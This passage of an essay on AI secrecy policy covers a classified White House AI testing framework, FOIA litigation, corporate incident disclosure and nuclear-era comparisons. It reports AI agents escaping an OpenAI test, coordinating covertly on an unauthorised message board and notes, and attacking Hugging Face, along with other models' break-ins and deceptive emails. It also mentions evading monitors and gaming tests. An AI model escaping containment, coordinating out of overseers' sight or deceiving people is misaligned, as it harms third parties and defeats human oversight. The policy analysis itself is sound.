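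The most useful criticism came from Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he accepted that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but thought narrow restrictions could do this. He saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. In 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers made a similar distinction when they proposed announcing a policy on the hydrogen bomb while keeping its ignition method secret. The White House has done nearly the reverse by keeping its policy secret, although the public knows a review exists.

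Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a law on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to oversee it. The NSA is well qualified to judge a new model's cyber capabilities, but it also breaks into foreign networks and may want to use those capabilities itself. It would have a stake in the result of its own review, as the AEC did when it judged the safety of its own bomb plants.

### A request for the records

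Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the review, and said it was not seeking the classified test or the thresholds. The group asked the court to hurry because companies release new models every few weeks or months, and each release might pass through a review whose rules nobody outside had seen.

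The government responded to the suit with 132 pages of documents. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people taking part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

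*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of that refusal. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They included the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and a draft of an executive order on AI security. The other 28 were mostly emails telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access. The office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal deliberations.

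The national security claim is hard to reconcile with a White House official's description of the framework in August as unclassified, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only classified information. Officials may have classified it later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification, Executive Order 13526, allows them to classify a document after somebody requests it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. The government had also gone over the framework with representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies, which makes grave damage from its release less plausible unless all of them had security clearances.

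The other grounds are stronger for some records than others. The government says the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which companies have an ordinary commercial reason to protect. The exemption for internal deliberations fits a draft order much better than a finished framework that agencies are using. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. Judges have rarely overruled the government on national security under FOIA, so courts may well uphold the refusal even if the case for it is weak.

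Secrecy about the framework also affects safety research. Protect Democracy argued that people studying a recent failure of AI safeguards could not know whether the government's review tested for it. Scientists at Oak Ridge had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they investigated mercury in the streams without seeing Y-12's measurements. The AI researchers are probably better off, because they can run many of their own tests on the same models.

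### What companies keep to themselves

Most secrets about AI belong to companies, which can keep them without classification. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, just as they could not tell how much of the AEC's secrecy served security and how much served public relations. FOIA does not apply to private companies, so nobody can use it to request OpenAI's documents.

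Companies also decide when to report accidents, unless a law or contract requires a report. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

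Protect Democracy praises these reports as the kind of prompt disclosure that safety research needs. Six weeks is fast compared with the 46 years that plutonium at Paducah stayed hidden. But Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the problem back to early May, when agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. OpenAI seems to have worked this out only after the attack. If so, the case resembles Fernald, where the operators could not have warned anyone about dust they had not measured.

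Anthropic then confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations three times. In August Meta became the third major developer to report a breach during a test. Irregular, the contractor that had set up Meta's test incorrectly, said the mistake was the same type Anthropic had disclosed the week before. When several developers can make the same mistake, the first to notice it could protect the others by warning them quickly, as nobody did for Chernobyl's operators after the Leningrad accident.

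The government has not required quicker reports. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people want the government to take control of advanced AI research, as it did with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay critical of such comparisons, notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, has called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". Neither the recommendation nor Wright's comparison requires classification, but a project on that model is hard to imagine without it.

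Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies should protect their training methods as well as their finished models from foreign spies. He expected the government eventually to take over the work and move the core researchers to a secure site. One of his examples, the graphite measurement of 1940, supports his case well, but only a few physicists knew that result. Several competing companies now work on similar AI methods, so a secret at one of them is less likely to hold the others back.

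Existing law gives the government limited power to classify AI research. The Atomic Energy Act applies only to nuclear information, so AI ideas are not automatically secret. Executive Order 13526 covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it excludes basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Officials can therefore classify their own tests and the research they pay for. They could also offer companies contracts or access to secret data if they accept secrecy, as the AEC did with laser fusion companies. This is the easiest route, because a company that consents is unlikely to sue.

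The government would probably need a new law from Congress to classify research without the consent of the companies or universities doing it. That law would face the same prior-restraint objection as the *Progressive* injunction, and the government would probably have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Publishing a working method for attacking a power grid might meet that test, but publishing a more efficient way to train models almost certainly would not, even if foreign companies benefited.

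Courts have already considered whether computer code counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence before he could publish encryption software online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found the rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules before the court could rule again, avoiding a final decision as it had in the *Progressive* case. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

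It is less clear how courts would treat a trained model, which consists of billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument. A judge might see them more as a product than as speech. Restrictions on exporting models, like the one on Anthropic in June, are probably easier to defend than restrictions on scientific papers. They would also do less harm to science, because researchers could still publish their ideas.

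### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

The government owned the nuclear plants and employed most of the experts, whereas AI belongs to private companies. Gibbons points out that the heads of a few firms decide on their own to release models whose misuse could eventually harm millions of people. She quotes two experts who argue that the public release of such a capability has no nuclear equivalent. A country could keep its citizens from handling its secret bombs, but AI companies want as many customers as possible, and those customers need to know what the product can do wrong.

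A stolen bomb design was of little use without uranium, factories and tacit knowledge, but someone who steals a trained AI model can run it straight away on suitable computers. The theft could save a rival the time and cost of training. Protecting a trained model therefore matters more than protecting bomb drawings did.

Advanced computer chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, the scarce material that kept countries from building a bomb even after they understood the design. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, and governments can restrict their export. But chips have many ordinary uses, and running a copied model takes far fewer than training one. Controls on chips can slow a rival that wants to train its own model, but they offer much less protection once a model has leaked.

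Rivals also seem to catch up faster in AI. Nolan writes that open-weight models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep coming uncomfortably close to the best American models. Knowledge moves with people too. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist and three other senior researchers left to found their own company, which Groves's scientists could hardly have done during the war. In the model of when to release a secret, a secret whose starting benefit is ten times its yearly cost is worth keeping for 11.5 years if the rediscovery rate is 0.2 a year, but for only 2.3 years if the rate is 1 a year.

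Finally, nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably safe. Scientists at Los Alamos already understood the danger at wartime Oak Ridge, and the Army only had to let them explain it. With AI, secrecy may keep researchers from finding the answer as well as keep operators from hearing it. This is a reason to be more open about AI hazards than the AEC was about nuclear ones, but not about the models themselves, which are easier to steal and use than a bomb.

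### Which AI secrets are worth keeping

The table sorts AI information by the delay that secrecy could achieve and the harm it would do. The entries are judgements, because AI secrecy is too recent for there to be much evidence about its effects.

| Information | Delay secrecy could buy | Main cost | What could still be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Until a rival trains an equal model | Fewer people can study how the model works | Results from outside testers with access |
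| Test contents | As long as the test is in use | Outsiders cannot check the test | Methods and retired questions |
| Thresholds | Little | Companies and Congress cannot tell which models are covered | Definitions and general criteria |
| Test results | Weeks or months, while defenders fix weaknesses | Customers have to trust the company | Overall findings, with details later |
| Incidents | Usually weeks | Other companies repeat the failure | A quick warning, then a full report |
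| Safety methods | Little, except for details of monitoring | Less protection in other companies' models | Almost everything |

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which are effectively the model itself. Once they are out, anyone with enough computers can run them, remove their safeguards and make more copies, and nobody can take them back. Strauss's argument about releases that officials cannot undo applies better here than it did to most nuclear documents. Companies already protect their most valuable weights for commercial reasons, so the government does not need to classify them and can help with security instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June told agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres. It also warned that holding sensitive details about many companies'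 models in federal systems could attract attackers.

When a company keeps a model closed, outsiders cannot examine how it works inside. Researchers can examine open-weight models, and what they learn may apply to closed ones. Companies can reduce the problem by giving selected researchers supervised access, but they would then be choosing their own critics.

There are also good reasons to keep a test's contents secret. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to do well or badly on them, and the result will mean little. A cyber test may contain working attacks on systems that their owners have not repaired. But a secret test can be bad without the people who wrote it noticing. Because of secrecy, few outsiders could check the AEC's 1950 plutonium limit. The NSA could publish its methods and old questions and let outside experts with clearances examine the rest, as Congress's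 auditors examined the Green Run documents.

The case for secret thresholds is weaker. A developer who knows where the line is could stop just short of it, and foreign intelligence services might infer from an exact figure which attacks worry the NSA most. But the review is voluntary, so a company that wants to avoid it can decline to submit its model and would gain very little from knowing the threshold. With the thresholds secret, smaller companies cannot tell whether the rules apply to them, and nobody can check whether officials treat similar models alike. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) notes that the European Union publishes its criteria. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That measure is crude, but companies can plan around it and critics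 can argue that it is wrong.

Test results are more difficult because the news that something works can be valuable, as it was after Hiroshima. A report that a particular model is good at breaking into hospital networks would help criminals choose which model to get, but hospitals need the same information to protect themselves. The executive order's clearinghouse for software weaknesses could provide a release date, since the details lose most of their danger once the owners have fixed the systems.

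A permanent silence like the one at CAISSI is much harder to justify. Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes its tests of American models. Nolan reports that the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails and fake identities. Foreign governments can read these findings, so American silence hides little from them, but it keeps Americans from learning whether their own government agrees with what companies claim. As the Associated Press article points out, government researchers publish car crash test results so that the public can check companies' claims.

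Companies have two good reasons not to publish everything about an incident. A detailed account could teach others to repeat the attack, and the victim may still have the same weakness. Staff may also report fewer mistakes if they expect bad headlines, which is why nuclear operators share accident reports confidentially. Neither reason justifies waiting months to warn other developers who run similar tests. A company could warn them privately within days and publish a full account once the victim is safe. OpenAI's report shows that a company can publish such an account in about six weeks. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood, which gave the public a check on its version of events, though OpenAI chose who would do the checking.

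Safety methods include training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what agents do and keeping them inside a test environment. The best argument for keeping these methods secret is that someone who knows exactly how a monitor works may be able to evade it. Some methods may also make a model more capable, so publishing them could help a rival. But if a foreign company copies a better way to contain its agents, everyone those agents might have attacked benefits, including Americans. Companies could explain how a monitoring method works while keeping the settings of a particular monitor secret. A company that promotes safety as a selling point may be reluctant to share its methods, and classification would give it an official reason not to.
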